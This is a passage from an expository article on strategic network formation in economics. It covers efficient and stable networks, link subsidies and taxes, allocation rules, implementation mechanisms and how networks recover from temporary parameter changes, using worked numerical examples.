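If nodes differ, the efficient network may be neither complete nor a star. Heydari, Mosleh and Dalili (2015), in *Efficient Network Structures with Separable Heterogeneous Connection Costs*, give each node its own cost per link. In the efficient network, every node that has any links is linked to the node with the lowest cost. Two other nodes link only if their average cost is below b1 − b2. Suppose three of the company's employees have a link cost of 0.1 and the other nine have a link cost of 0.5. One of the three should be the centre, and the other two should also link to each other, because their average cost of 0.1 is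 below b1 − b2, which is 0.16.

In this case the employees would also keep the efficient network. But when costs differ between nodes, they may refuse an efficient link, because efficiency depends on the average cost and a link needs the consent of both ends. If two nodes have costs of 0.05 and 0.25, a link that shortens their distance from two steps to one adds 0.02 to total welfare, but the node with the higher cost would lose 0.09, so it refuses.

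Nodes can also differ in how much others benefit from reaching them. Olaizola and Valenciano (2021), in *Efficiency and stability in the connections model with heterogeneous nodes*, give an exact condition for this case. Neither the star nor the complete network is efficient if c/(b1 − b2) is above the average value of the two least valuable nodes and below the average value of the second and third most valuable. If all nodes are equally valuable, the two averages are equal, so no value of c/(b1 − b2) can lie between them.

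In one of the paper's examples, four nodes have values 4, 3, 2.5 and 0.5, δ = 0.5, and each link costs 0.5 at each end. The star around the most valuable node and the complete network both give total welfare of 9. The efficient network is that star plus a link between the second and third most valuable nodes. This link adds 1.375 in benefits and costs 1, raising total welfare to 9.375. The efficient network can leave out a node if its value is low enough.

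Persitz's model is closer to the k-star. It has two types of agent, and everybody prefers to reach the first type. When link costs are medium and this preference is strong enough, the preferred agents all link to each other, and each of the remaining agents can link to any one of them. All such networks are stable, including k-stars with the preferred agents as centres, but in the efficient one all the remaining agents link to the same centre.

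Suppose that δ = 0.8 and that a connection is worth 6 between two preferred agents, 1 between a preferred and a non-preferred agent, and 0.5 between two non-preferred agents. The k-star is then stable at any c between 0.16 and 0.8, whereas with equal nodes c must be exactly 0.288 for a k-star to be stable at every size. For the company of twelve at c = 0.5, a 3-star loses 4.5% of the efficient total, compared with 9.9% if all employees are equal. The loss is smaller because the pairs three steps apart are now the least valuable. The efficient network is unattractive to the agent who has to connect all the leaves, because each direct link to a leaf brings it 0.3, while reaching the same leaf through another centre would bring 0.64.

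In *Efficient networks in connections models with heterogeneous nodes and links*, Olaizola and Valenciano (2022) also let the strength of each link depend on how much the two nodes it joins invest. In an efficient network, one of the most valuable nodes still links to every other connected node, and pairs with a higher combined value have stronger connections. All these efficient networks have such a hub, but a k-star with two or more centres does not, and neither does a balanced bipartite network with at least two nodes on each side. So in these models, apart from exact ties, differences between the members can reduce the welfare lost by choosing one of these targets but cannot eliminate it.

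## What can transfers and link-specific payments achieve?

So far, the designer has set one link cost and one entry factor for all agents. If payments can depend on who links to whom, the designer can make any network the only stable one, whatever network the agents start from. To do this, the designer must treat agents differently based on who they are, and usually needs outside money. Payment rules that treat all agents alike and only divide what the network produces are weaker, and sometimes cannot keep even the efficient network stable.

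### A price for each link

Suppose there are no rents and the designer lists each link in the target network. The agent at each end of a listed link receives a subsidy s, and the agent at each end of any other link pays a tax t. In the connections model, a simple calculation shows how large s and t must be.

As in the case of the complete network, a new link raises each end's benefits by at least b1 − b2. Both agents therefore want a link on the list, in every possible network, if

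s > c − (b1 − b2)

The most that any link can bring an agent is b1 from the other end and b2 from each of the remaining n − 2 agents, if all of them were out of reach before. Nobody wants a link that is not on the list if

t > b1 + (n − 2)b2 − c

When both conditions hold, which links an agent wants no longer depends on the rest of the network. Every step of an improving path either adds a target link or removes a link that is not in the target, so each step brings the network one link closer to the target. The path therefore cannot cycle, and it ends only at the target.

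For a star of ten nodes at c = 0.3, the subsidy must be just above 0.14 and the tax just above 5.62. Nobody pays the tax once the star has formed. The star has nine links with two ends each, so the subsidies total about 2.52, compared with a total welfare of 55.08.

The designer can often pay less if the agents start without links. The tax then keeps non-target links from forming, so a target link only has to be worth its cost in a network that contains only target links. The table compares the two cases for the company of twelve at c = 0.5, where the tax must be above 6.7.

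| Target network | Total welfare before payments | Subsidies needed from any start | Subsidies needed from no links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star | 77.0 | 7.48 | 0 |
| 2-star | 70.6 | 7.48 | 0 |
| 3-star | 69.4 | 8.16 | 0 |
| Balanced bipartite network | 60.0 | 24.48 | 15.26 |
| Complete network | 39.6 | 44.88 | 44.88 |

In a star or a 2-star, each link is the only connection between two parts of the network, so it is worth at least b1 − c = 0.3 to the agent at each end. The third link among the centres of the 3-star is worth 0.044 to each end once the leaves are in place. When all links cost the same, an exact link cost of 0.288 was necessary for k-stars of every size, but here the threat of a tax is enough. The denser networks require actual payments because they contain links that the agents would otherwise cut.

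Subsidies can also produce the star of ten nodes at c = 1, which is efficient but never forms by itself. A subsidy of 0.84 per link end costs 15.12 in total and makes each direct link worth b2 = 0.64, the same as a contact two steps away. The centre and the leaves then each get 9 × 0.64 = 5.76. If the designer recovers the money through a levy of 1.512 per person, everybody keeps about 4.25. The levy does not affect anyone's choices as long as people without links also pay it.

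The scheme demands more from the designer than a uniform cost does. The designer must choose which employee will be the centre, whereas one-by-one entry leaves this to the agents. The designer must also observe links. At c = 0.1, two leaves of a star would each gain 0.06 by linking if they avoided the tax, so they have a reason to hide the link. A company can hardly observe informal contact, such as conversations over lunch, even though it can see who works on which project.

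### Can a rule that names nobody do the same?

Jackson and Wolinsky studied a more restricted designer, who can only divide the value that a network produces. An allocation rule specifies how much each agent gets in each network. They required two properties of it:

- Anonymity: an agent's share depends on its position and on what the various networks are worth, but not on its name.
- Component balance: each connected group divides exactly what it produces, as long as its value does not depend on how other groups are organised.

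They proved that with three or more agents, no rule with both properties makes at least one efficient network pairwise stable for every assignment of values to networks. One example with three agents is enough to prove this. A network with one link and the triangle are each worth 1, while a line with two links is worth 13/12, so the line is efficient.

In the one-link network, the two linked agents must share the value of 1 equally and get 1/2 each. In the triangle, everybody gets 1/3. The middle agent of the line can cut a link and get 1/2, so it must receive at least that much to stay. The two ends are in identical positions and receive the same amount. If that amount were below 1/3, both would gain by linking and forming the triangle. The line therefore has to pay out at least

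1/2 + 1/3 + 1/3 = 14/12

but it produces only 13/12. The same conflict arises for any value of the line between 1 and 7/6. For more than three agents, it is enough to assign a value of zero to every network that involves anyone else.

The shortfall is only 1/12, and a designer with outside money could cover it. Jackson proves that the impossibility holds even under a weaker standard of efficiency, where a network is acceptable if no other network, under any rule with these two properties, would make somebody better off and nobody worse off. For example, suppose that five agents produce 10 in the complete network, while a triangle and a separate pair produce 9 and 2. The split network produces more in total, but each agent in the pair would get 1 instead of 2, so the complete network is acceptable.

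### When dividing the value does work

The theorem rules out a rule that works for all values, but a rule may still work for the values a designer faces. One candidate divides each connected group's value equally among its members. Jackson and Wolinsky show that an efficient network is stable under this rule exactly when splitting a group by cutting one link never leaves either part with a higher value per member than the whole group had. The line in the three-agent example fails this test because its value per member is 13/36, and cutting a link leaves a pair with 1/2 per member.

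The efficient star in the connections model is stable when its members share its value equally. At c = 1, each member of a ten-node star gets about 4.25, and the centre would get only 3.63 if it dropped a leaf. But the star does not form from an empty network, because the first two agents to link would get −0.2 each. A third member raises each agent's share to 0.16, so the designer has to subsidise only the first link, and only until the third agent joins.

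Other ways of sharing can make an efficient network unstable. Jackson and Wolinsky consider side payments that reflect equal bargaining power, so that the two agents on every link gain equally from it. In a line of three, each end agent then pays the middle one a third of b2. At c = 0.3 in the running example, the middle agent gets 1.43 and each end agent gets 0.93. The end agents would get 1.00 each in a triangle, so they link, and total welfare falls from 3.28 to 3.00. The payment has the same effect as a rent share of one third, which raises the lowest link cost at which a star is stable to 0.373.

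This rule, known as the Myerson value, pays each agent the average amount by which the agent raises the network's value when agents are added one by one in random order. Jackson proves that under this rule a stable network always exists and improving paths never cycle. A designer who uses it can therefore count on the network settling, though the final network may be inefficient.

A designer who wants efficiency for every assignment of values has to give up one of the two properties. If the designer gives up component balance, dividing the total equally among all agents is enough, because everybody then wants the total to be as large as possible. In the three-agent example, each agent gets 13/36 in the line and 1/3 after any change. But if only two agents are linked, they have to give a third of what they produce to the agent who contributes nothing, so they would do better to leave and keep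 1/2 each.

Equal division also makes it harder for a designer to sustain a target network that is not efficient. When the company of twelve forms a 2-star at c = 0.5, a link from a leaf to the other centre raises the total from 70.6 to 71.2, because the leaf is now closer to five other leaves. Each employee gets a twelfth of the increase, so the leaf and that centre agree to the link, and the network is no longer a 2-star.

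The designer could instead relax anonymity. Jackson describes a rule by Dutta and Mutuswami that keeps component balance and makes some efficient network stable whenever every network with links has a positive value. The rule treats agents alike in some efficient stable networks but can favour some agents elsewhere. This can help in the three-agent example. Suppose each agent gets 13/36 in any line, but agent 2 gets only 1/3 when it is in a pair, and its partner gets 2/3. Agent 2 then has no reason to leave the middle of the line 1–2–3, and agents 1 and 3 would lose by forming a triangle.

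The unequal treatment occurs only in networks that should not last. But the line is not the only stable network under these payments. If agents 1 and 3 link first, they get 1/2 each, and neither will then link to agent 2, because doing so would put them in the middle of a line, where they would get only 13/36. A rule can therefore make an efficient network stable without leading the agents to form it.

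Jackson proves that the designer can keep both properties whenever a network's value depends only on its shape and some efficient network gives every linked agent at least two links. Cutting one link in such a network leaves no agent without links. But equal division within each group may not be enough. In one of Jackson's examples, a ring of three is worth 6, a ring of four is worth 20, and the two rings joined by a bridge are worth 28. Equal division gives each agent 4, so the agent at the larger ring's end of the bridge would cut it to get 5. A suitable rule must pay that agent at least 5, which leaves at most 23 for the other six.

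### Bargaining and pledging while linking

The agents can also divide the value themselves. In *Network formation with sequential demands* (Currarini and Morelli, 2000), agents move in a fixed order, each naming the partners it wants and demanding a payoff. A link forms if both agents name each other, but a connected group loses all its links if its members' demands add up to more than the group's value.

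Currarini and Morelli prove that every subgame perfect equilibrium network is efficient if a link that holds a group together always adds value. In a subgame perfect equilibrium, each agent makes its best move at every stage, correctly foreseeing how later agents will respond. In the connections model, the condition on values holds whenever c is below b1. For c between 0.16 and 0.8, this game therefore always ends in a star, without any payment from the designer.

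In the example with values 1, 13/12 and 1, agent 1 names both others and demands 13/24, half the value of the line. Agent 2 names agent 1 and demands the other half. Agent 3 accepts a payoff of zero, because it would also get zero by refusing. If agent 1 demanded more, agent 2 would name only agent 3 and demand slightly less than agent 1 did. Agent 3 would then choose agent 2, and agent 1 would be left out. The efficient line forms because shares depend on the order in which agents speak as well as on their positions, so the impossibility theorem does not apply.

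It is uncertain how far this result extends. Jackson points out that the early movers are so strong because the game ends after the last agent has spoken, and it is unclear what would happen if agents could revise their demands. In a working-paper version, Currarini and Morelli note that the result fails if agents can demand only relative shares instead of fixed amounts.

In *Subscription mechanisms for network formation*, Mutuswami and Winter consider a planner who knows what links cost but not what they are worth to each agent. Agents announce in turn whom they want to link with and how much they will contribute to the costs. Every subgame perfect equilibrium leads to an efficient network, and the contributions cover the costs. According to Jackson's account, this requires the agents' benefits to increase with the size of the network. The agents end up with unequal payoffs, but a two-stage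 version of the mechanism corrects this.

Both procedures need agents who can work out the rest of the game, unlike the myopic agents of the entry process. Woodard and Parkes (2003), in *Strategyproof Mechanisms for Ad Hoc Network Formation*, aim for rules that require less reasoning from agents. Under a strategyproof rule, no agent can gain by misreporting its own costs and benefits, whatever the others report. They study peer-to-peer computer systems, where agents may try to influence the network to cut their own costs or capture more value.

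The best-known strategyproof rules are the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanisms. A planner collects reports, chooses the network with the largest reported total, and sets payments so that each agent ends up with what its presence adds to that total. Agents then have no reason to lie, but the payments can be expensive. With three agents and c = 0.5, the line has a total of 2.48 and a pair only 0.60, so each agent adds 1.88. The three agents must therefore end up with 5.64 between them. The line provides only 2.48 of this, so the planner has to find the other 3.16 from outside.

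Hougaard and Tvede (2025), in *Implementation of Welfare Maximizing Networks*, study a planner who knows none of the values, while the agents know all of them. They look for rules that fully implement welfare-maximising networks, meaning that no equilibrium has any other outcome. This is close to the uniqueness that Dhamal and Narahari want, but the target is again the efficient network.

### Promises that cost nothing

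A designer may be able to influence the agents by promising payments that it never has to make. *K-Implementation* (Monderer and Tennenholtz, 2011) studies an outside party who cannot change the rules of a game or forbid any choice, but can promise payments that depend on what the players do. The players must believe the promises, and the outside party must be able to observe their choices. The only assumption about the players' rationality is that they avoid dominated strategies. A strategy is dominated if another one is never worse and sometimes better.

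Monderer and Tennenholtz prove that the cost of securing a chosen outcome is the sum of each player's largest possible gain from deviating alone. The cost is zero exactly when the outcome is already a Nash equilibrium.

In Myerson's game, everybody names partners at once. Suppose there are three players, A, B and C, with c = 0.5, and the designer wants a star with B at the centre. The plan is for A and C to name only B, and for B to name both of them. This is an equilibrium, but so is everybody naming nobody. The designer promises each player a payment of 1 if that player follows the plan and at least one of the others does not.

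| If the others | A's payoff from following the plan | A's best payoff from anything else |
|---|---|---|
| Both follow the plan | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Name nobody | 0 + 1 | 0 |
| Link to each other, and only C names A | 0 + 1 | 0.94 |

The last row shows the most that any player can gain by deviating from the plan. The promised payment is larger than this gain, so following the plan is never worse for A than another choice, and it is better whenever somebody else deviates. The same holds for B and C. All three therefore follow the plan, the star forms, and the designer owes nothing.

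If c is 0.9, the same star is not an equilibrium, because B gets −0.2 and could get 0 by naming nobody. A and C have no reason to deviate, so securing the star costs 0.2, which the designer must actually pay to B.

The free version has weaknesses that grow with the network. If A also names C, the links don't change and A still gets 0.94. But A has departed from the plan, so the designer owes B and C 1 each, and they could reward A for deviating. In the company of twelve at c = 0.5, an employee could gain up to 6.7 by deviating, so a uniform promise would have to be about 7. A single deviation would then cost the company 7 for each of the other eleven employees, or 77 in total, which is as much as the whole star is worth to its members. Smaller promises tailored to each situation would reduce this risk.

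Nash equilibrium also rules out only gains from one player deviating alone. At c = 0.1, the star of three is still an equilibrium of the naming game, so by the theorem the designer can secure it at no cost. But A and C would each gain 0.06 if they named each other as well as B. The promise gives each of them a reason to break such an agreement, since a player who sticks to the designer's plan while the other deviates collects 1. That may be enough to prevent the link if they choose secretly and at the same time. If they can talk and then form the link together, the designer needs to tax the link.

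### Is it better to subsidise links or people?

In *Network Interventions*, agents choose how much effort to make and how much to invest in each of their links. The strength of a link is the sum of what the two agents invest in it. Each agent gets more out of its own effort when the agents it is linked to work harder, as when two firms collaborate on research. The planner wants more activity and must decide how much of a limited budget, if any, to spend on links rather than effort.

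In equilibrium, agent i's investment in its link with j is

g(i,j) = [ρ · aᵢ · aⱼ + s(i,j) + σ(i,j)] / f(i,j)

if it invests at all. Here aᵢ and aⱼ are the two efforts, ρ measures how strongly they reinforce each other, and f sets the cost of investing in the link. The term s is the value the link would have even without any effort, and σ is the subsidy on it.

The planner should not subsidise a link if s is zero or positive. If s is negative, the best policy subsidises a link whenever both agents invest in it and the policy pays both for their effort. This does not depend on how much links cost relative to effort.

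Effort subsidies also strengthen links, because agents invest more in links to active partners. For any small increase in a link subsidy, some combination of effort subsidies has the same effect on the planner's goal. But the link subsidy is also paid on the part of the link that already exists, which makes it more expensive than the effort subsidies when s is zero or positive. When s is negative, agents invest little in the link on their own, and subsidizing it directly can be cheaper.

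The conclusion reverses if agents choose their links without considering effort. For example, students may pick friends for social reasons, while their school cares about how much they study. If spillovers between students are strong enough, the best policy subsidises only links. This reversal holds in a limiting case where the planner's budget must become very small, because otherwise the planner could raise effort without bound.

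In earlier research, planners could change the network directly. *Network Interventions* credits Sun, Zhao and Zhou (2023) with showing that any policy aimed only at links has the same outcome as some policy aimed only at individuals. Kor, Liu, Zenou and Zhou (2025) work out how a planner should divide a budget between the two kinds of policy when both are possible.

These results do not apply to a designer who wants a particular network shape. Under the formula for g(i,j), any two agents who make some effort invest in their link whenever s is zero or positive. All agents in this model make some effort, so every pair ends up linked. The planner can pay for stronger links but cannot tax unwanted ones, so it cannot produce a star. A designer who needs two active agents to stay unlinked has to make their link costly.

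## What happens when the conditions fail for a while?

The cost of a contact in a company changes over the years. If a busy quarter pushes it outside the range for the target network, a newcomer may join in the wrong place, and members may add or cut the wrong links. Dhamal and Narahari simulated these lapses to see whether the network regains its target shape once the old conditions return. Some networks recover when the next newcomer joins, while others move further from the target with every newcomer.

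### Counting the wrong links

They measure the damage by graph edit distance, the fewest link additions and deletions that would turn the network into one of the target shape. Any node may fill any position, so they use the assignment of nodes to positions that requires the fewest changes.

For a star, the only choice is which node becomes the centre. Suppose the network has n nodes and e links, and the chosen node has d links. It needs n − 1 − d more, and the e − d links that do not touch it have to go. The total is n + e − 2d − 1, which is smallest for the node with the highest degree Δ:

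distance to a star = n + e − 2Δ − 1

For a circle of four, this gives 4 + 4 − 4 − 1 = 3. One node links to the node opposite it, and the opposite node cuts its two other links. The distance to a complete network is the number of missing links, n(n − 1)/2 − e.

Both formulas also follow from a theorem that Limmer and Kriege (2026) prove in *On the Complexity of Graph Edit Distance in Restricted Graph Classes*. The distance between any two networks equals their total number of links minus twice the largest number of links they can have in common. A network shares at most Δ links with a star and all its e links with a complete network. For arbitrary networks, finding the largest common part is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in time that grows only as a power of the network's size. This is true even if both networks are trees.

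Dhamal and Narahari found a workable algorithm for k-stars:

1. Choose k nodes as centres.
2. Add every missing link between them, and delete every link between two other nodes.
3. Assign the other nodes evenly to the centres, keeping as many of their existing links to centres as possible.
4. Repeat this for every choice of k nodes and take the smallest total.

Step 3 is a maximum-flow problem, like sending as much water as possible through pipes. Each centre can send one unit to each leaf it is already linked to, up to the number of leaves it is allowed. The links worth keeping are those whose units arrive. The running time grows in proportion to n^(k+2), or n⁵ for a 3-star.

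For a balanced bipartite network, the task is to split the nodes into two equal groups with as many links as possible between them. *A (probably) optimal algorithm for Bisection on bounded-treewidth graphs* (2020) proves that this is NP-hard even for networks that are already bipartite. But twenty nodes have only 92,378 such splits, so a computer can try them all.

The distance counts the links that differ from the chosen network, not the harm they cause. It is 1 if two leaves of the company's star link to each other, and 2 if an employee links to a leaf instead of the centre. But in both cases exactly one pair of employees can exchange news that the centre has not checked.

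### A disturbance that lasts for one entry

Dhamal and Narahari first kept the conditions outside the required range throughout the process. Completely different networks formed because they were stable under the new conditions. The researchers therefore studied a shorter disturbance, which the network's owner notices and corrects.

In these simulations, the benefits are powers of δ = 0.8, as in the running example. Either the link cost c or the entry factor c0 lies outside its range by 2% of the range's length while one newcomer enters and the network settles. For a star with γ = 0.1, this puts c about 0.012 outside its range. Where the conditions require one exact cost, c is off by 0.01. The owner then restores the conditions, and the next newcomer enters at once. Disturbances of 5% and 10% gave almost the same results.

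The restored values of c, c0 and the rent share γ are low, middle or high, which means about 10%, 50% or 90% of the way through each range. Dhamal and Narahari ran each combination several times, because nodes move in random order. They distinguish four outcomes:

- No change: the network keeps its target shape throughout.
- Recovery: the shape is wrong at first, but returns after some further entries.
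- Constant error: the shape never returns, but the distance stops growing.
- Growing error: the distance increases as more nodes enter.

### How a star recovers or fails to

A fee that is slightly too high while one node enters can lead to any of the last three outcomes. For example, a star has five nodes with centre Y, no rents and c = 0.2. If the entry factor rises just above 0.128 while a sixth node, X, enters, X joins a leaf, L.

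X would now like a link to Y, but Y refuses because the link would bring it 0.16 and cost 0.2. The other three leaves are three steps from X. A link between X and any one of them adds 0.288 to the benefits of both, so X links to all three. X and Y are now both hubs, linked to the same four leaves.

When the fee returns to its range, the seventh node joins one of the hubs. The other hub is then three steps from the newcomer, so those two link as well. Every later newcomer also links to both hubs. With n nodes, the network has 2(n − 2) links and each hub has n − 2 of them, so the distance to a star is n − 1, which grows from 5 at six nodes to 19 at twenty. The low fee cannot restore the star, because it leads newcomers to the node with the most links, and there are now two such nodes.

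The outcome is different if γ = 0.1 and c = 0.5. X still enters through L, but links to the other leaves are now too expensive. Y shares with L the rent for connecting X to the other three leaves. A direct link to X would bring Y another 0.077 in rent per leaf, or 0.23 in total. But reaching X directly is worth only 0.3 to Y, compared with 0.576 through L, a loss of 0.276. The loss exceeds the extra rent, so Y doesn't want the link yet.

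The seventh node joins Y under the restored fee. With a fourth leaf, the extra rent rises to 0.307, so Y and X link. X and L are then both better off reaching each other through Y than keeping their own link, so one of them cuts it, which restores the star.

Without rents, Y would have no such reason to link to X at c = 0.5. X would stay attached to L, all later nodes would join Y, and the distance would remain 2.

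The table shows what Dhamal and Narahari found for stars when c was too low or c0 too high while the fourth or a later node was entering. The restored value of c0 made no difference.

| Restored link cost | Low rent share | Middle rent share | High rent share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Growing error | Growing error | Growing error |
| Middle | Constant error after a low c, recovery after a high c0 | Recovery | Constant error |
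| High | Recovery | Recovery | Constant error |

The order of moves can also affect which network forms. With γ = 0.1 and c = 0.28, close to the low value in the simulations, if X moves first, Y accepts a link and the star returns. If one of the other leaves moves first, it links to X, and the network with two hubs forms.

The network suffered no lasting damage when the link cost rose slightly above the star's range. The second node stayed out until the cost came down, and a disturbance at any later entry had no effect. Without rents, however, a centre would start cutting its links as soon as c exceeded 0.8, until nobody had any. When the cost came down again, all members would be present but unlinked, and they would no longer be certain to form a star.

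Dhamal and Narahari say that changing the conditions during growth may also produce useful networks that no fixed conditions would. The network with two hubs could be one of them. A company that wants a backup for its central employee could charge a high fee for one entry and a low fee for the others. At c = 0.2 without rents, twelve employees would then form a network with 20 links, in which either hub could leave without disconnecting anyone else.

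### Complete and two-sided networks

The complete network is the easiest to repair. When the cost c was slightly too high, members dropped links or did not form them, but the network was complete again after the next entry, because any starting network becomes complete when c is below 0.16.

A fee slightly above its limit does not damage a complete network either. At worst, a newcomer waits outside until the fee falls. With c = 0.1, no rents and a fee 2% too high, newcomers would have to wait only from the 57th node on.

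For the balanced bipartite network, setting the cost too low has a very different effect from setting it too high. A cost slightly below the range caused a deviation only when the fourth node entered, leaving the four-node network three link changes from its target. In most runs the next entry restored the target shape, though some runs needed as many as nine entries.

A cost slightly too high had no effect up to the fifth node. From the sixth node on, it regularly led to growing error, whatever values the owner restored afterwards. At twenty nodes, such networks were at an average distance of about 50 from the target, which has only 100 links.

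Tiny gains can start this failure. Suppose c = 0.29 and there are no rents. A, B and C are on one side of the network, D and E are on the other, and a sixth node, F, has just joined A. If A moves next, it will cut its link to D, because it would save 0.29 and lose only 0.288 in benefits. F and D are then four steps apart, and a link is worth at least 0.39 to each of them, so they link even though both belong on the same side.

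The network now contains the five-node ring F–A–E–B–D, so it cannot be two-sided, because the sides would have to alternate around the ring and five is odd. Bringing c back to 0.25 does not remove the link between F and D, since without it they would again be four steps apart. It also does not restore the link between A and D, because they can now reach each other through F and a direct link would add only 0.16.

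A fee that is too low does much less harm. It has no effect when the two groups are equal in size. Otherwise the newcomer joins the larger group, so a network that should have two groups of three has groups of four and two. The distance is 5, because one node has to cut two links and add three. Under the restored fee, the seventh node joins the group of two, and the network is balanced again. In general, a mistake at an even size n leaves a distance of n − 1, and the next entry corrects it. The fourth node is again an exception, because correcting a mistake there takes up to nine further entries in some runs.

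### Networks with several centres

For k-stars with three or more centres, a cost slightly below b1 − b3 led to growing error at every entry that Dhamal and Narahari disturbed. A cost slightly too high did so only while some centre had a single leaf.

If the fee is too low for a while, new entries repair the network once the fee is restored. Suppose a 3-star with ten nodes has three, two and two leaves at its centres. The eleventh node should join a centre with two leaves, but joins the one with three. The distance is then 2, because one leaf is at the wrong centre. Once the fee is restored, the next two nodes join the other two centres, and the leaves are evenly spread again. A k-star never needs more than k − 1 further entries to recover in this way.

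A fee that is too high is more dangerous, because the newcomer may join a leaf. Other links then change too, and the error grows. The network tolerates a larger excess when its centres have more leaves. The smallest 3-star tolerates none. If each centre has two leaves, the entry factor can exceed its limit by 0.034 before a newcomer prefers a leaf. With five leaves per centre, the margin is 0.068.

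### Choosing values with a margin

Dhamal and Narahari conclude that the network is more sensitive to errors in the link cost c than to errors of similar size in the entry fee c0. Judging by the payoffs, this is probably because a wrong fee misplaces one newcomer, though others may then respond, while a wrong link cost can give any member a reason to add or cut links. A designer can also make a wrong fee harmless by stopping all entry until the fee is back in range, but this does not help with a wrong link cost, because existing members respond to it too.

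For a star, the designer should keep the link cost c well above its lower limit. The star could recover from both kinds of disturbance only with a high cost and a low rent share, or with a middle or high cost and a middle rent share. However, members pay the higher cost on every link, so a designer who is confident of keeping the conditions steady may prefer a lower one.

For a balanced bipartite network, it is best to keep the cost away from its upper limit. With γ = 0.05, the range is 0.2304 to 0.288, so a cost in the middle is only 0.029 below the upper limit. After the fourth node enters, the cost can fall to 0.192 without harm, so a cost of 0.24 leaves a margin of 0.048 on both sides for the rest of the process.

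A designer who wants a k-star should be most careful when the first agents join the base graph. Alternatively, the designer can start from the larger base graph with two leaves per centre, which leaves a margin in both directions.

This advice is more reliable about which limits to avoid than about how much margin to leave. Dhamal and Narahari report results for networks of up to about twenty nodes, use a single value of δ, and disturb one parameter during one entry. They don't say how often each outcome occurred. Two disturbances in a row, or a cost and a fee disturbed at the same time, could have different effects. If benefits fell faster with distance, different links would be worth adding or cutting.

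### When the old conditions do not return

Dhamal and Narahari give no detailed results for a permanent change, but other models suggest that its effect depends on what the agents have already built. Smaldino, D'Souza and Maoz (2016), in *Resilience by Structural Entrenchment*, let agents form a network at a low link cost and then raise the cost for good. In the simplest version, an agent with t links that belongs to z triangles gets

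t − c · t² + d · z

where d is the value of a triangle. The cost parameter c rises from 0.2 to 0.6. At the higher cost, going from one link to two costs an agent 1.8 and brings a benefit of only 1, so nobody takes a second link and triangles never form. But an agent already in a triangle would lose 1 + d by cutting a link, and keeps both links if d is at least 0.8.

In simulations with 40 agents, if d was below 0.8, the network shrank to what it would have been at the high cost. If d was above 1.2, it kept as many links as if the cost had never risen. When agents sometimes acted at random, the older links eventually disappeared, but with an error rate of 1% this took about 100 rounds.

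*The Rise and Fall of a Networked Society*, by Marsili, Vega-Redondo and Slanina, presents another model, in which links disappear at random while agents search for new ones. A dense network can survive when conditions worsen moderately, because searching works well only when many links already exist. According to *Phenomenological Models of Socio-Economic Network Dynamics*, real social networks can also be dense or sparse in apparently similar environments.

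These payoffs differ from those in the connections model, so the numbers from one do not apply to the other. But a target network can persist for the same reason. For example, the company's two-sided network stays in place under conditions that would produce a star if the network started from a single node. Unwanted links can be just as persistent. Restoring the original cost and fee may not remove them, so the designer may have to pay members to cut them.

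## Do the results hold for other payoffs and other kinds of agents?

The results for the star hold under most of the changes that other models make to payoffs and agents. The balanced bipartite network depends more on the original assumptions, although it does well when agents are rewarded only for connecting their own contacts. Networks with three or more centres are the hardest to sustain, but differences in link costs can help sustain them.

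### When one side pays for the link

In the connections model, both agents must agree to a link and both pay for it. In *A Noncooperative Model of Network Formation*, Bala and Goyal (2000) let an agent form a link alone and at its own expense, as with a link to a website. Nash equilibrium is a suitable test here because nobody needs another agent's consent. In a strict equilibrium, any agent that changed its links would do worse.

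Suppose an agent gains 1 from each agent it can reach, at any distance, and a link costs less than 1. If benefits flow only to the agent who pays for the link, the only strict equilibrium is a circle in which each agent pays for one link. If benefits flow both ways, the only strict equilibrium is a star whose centre pays for every link.

*One-way Flow Networks* (Galeotti, 2004) uses an example with three agents to show why it matters whether an equilibrium is strict when benefits flow one way. Agent 1 pays for links to agents 2 and 3, and each of them pays for a link to agent 1. No agent can do better by changing its links, so this is an equilibrium. It is not strict, because agent 2 could link to 3 instead of 1 and still reach both. Agent 1 could then drop its link to 3 and still reach 3 through 2, which would leave a circle. *Self-Organization in Communication Networks* (Bala and Goyal,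 1997) proves that its dynamic process always ends in a circle or in a network without links.

Suppose benefits flow both ways and agent i pays for a link to j, who has another contact, k. Agent i could link to k instead and still reach everyone. In a strict equilibrium, agents therefore pay only for links to agents who have no other contacts. The only connected network like this is the star whose centre pays for every link.

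These results change if benefits shrink with distance. *A Unifying Model of Strategic Network Formation* (Olaizola and Valenciano, 2015) restates Bala and Goyal's results for two-way benefits with decay. The table applies them to the company of twelve, where only one side of each link now pays c.

| Link cost c | In the running example | Strict equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| Below b1 − b2 | Below 0.16 | The complete network and no other |
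| Between b1 − b2 and b1 | 0.16 to 0.8 | Every star, whoever pays for its links, and sometimes other networks |
| Between b1 and b1 + (n − 2)b2 | 0.8 to 7.2 | The empty network and, among stars, only those whose leaves pay |
| Above b1 + (n − 2)b2 | Above 7.2 | The empty network, but no star |

The star can last at much higher costs if the leaves pay for the links. When both ends share the cost equally, the centre drops its leaves once a link costs more than 1.6 in total. If the leaves pay the whole cost, the star lasts up to a cost of 7.2, close to the 8.0 at which its total welfare reaches zero. But the first two agents would not link at a cost above 0.8, so the designer would have to help them form that first link.

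The balanced bipartite network is not stable under this change. The company's two sections of six have 36 links between them, so somebody has to pay for at least three. An employee who pays for three of their six links could replace all three with one link to a colleague in their own section, who is in contact with everybody in the other section. This loses 0.32 in benefits and saves 2c, so the employee gains at any c above 0.16. An employee who pays for more links can gain in the same way, although one who pays for all six has to keep one of them.

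Networks with several centres are harder to sustain because a centre can no longer refuse a link from a leaf. If each centre has m leaves, a leaf gains b1 − b2 + m(b2 − b3) before costs by linking to another centre. In a network with three or more centres, a centre loses the same amount by cutting its own link to that other centre. So whatever a link costs, at least one of them can change its links without losing, and the network is never a strict equilibrium. A 2-star can be a strict equilibrium if the centres pay for the links to their leaves, but in the running example only with at most four leaves per centre.

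Even slight decay makes many other shapes possible. *Two-way Flow Networks with Small Decay* (De Jaegher and Kamphorst, 2010) studies decay so small that nobody pays for a second route to the same agent. In a strict equilibrium, each payer links to the best-informed agent in the part of the network that the link connects them to. In large populations, both compact networks and very long ones can meet this condition. The star whose leaves pay for the links remains an equilibrium at higher link costs than any other network. Hojman and Szeidl found that this star is the only equilibrium, but according to De Jaegher and Kamphorst, that result requires a large population, a limit on how far information travels, and benefits that level off strongly enough.

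### When brokers share the surplus

Goyal and Vega-Redondo keep mutual consent but change the benefits. Every connected pair of agents produces a surplus of 1, whatever the distance between them. The pair splits this surplus equally with any agents who lie on every path between them. The centre of a star therefore gets a third of the surplus from every pair of leaves.

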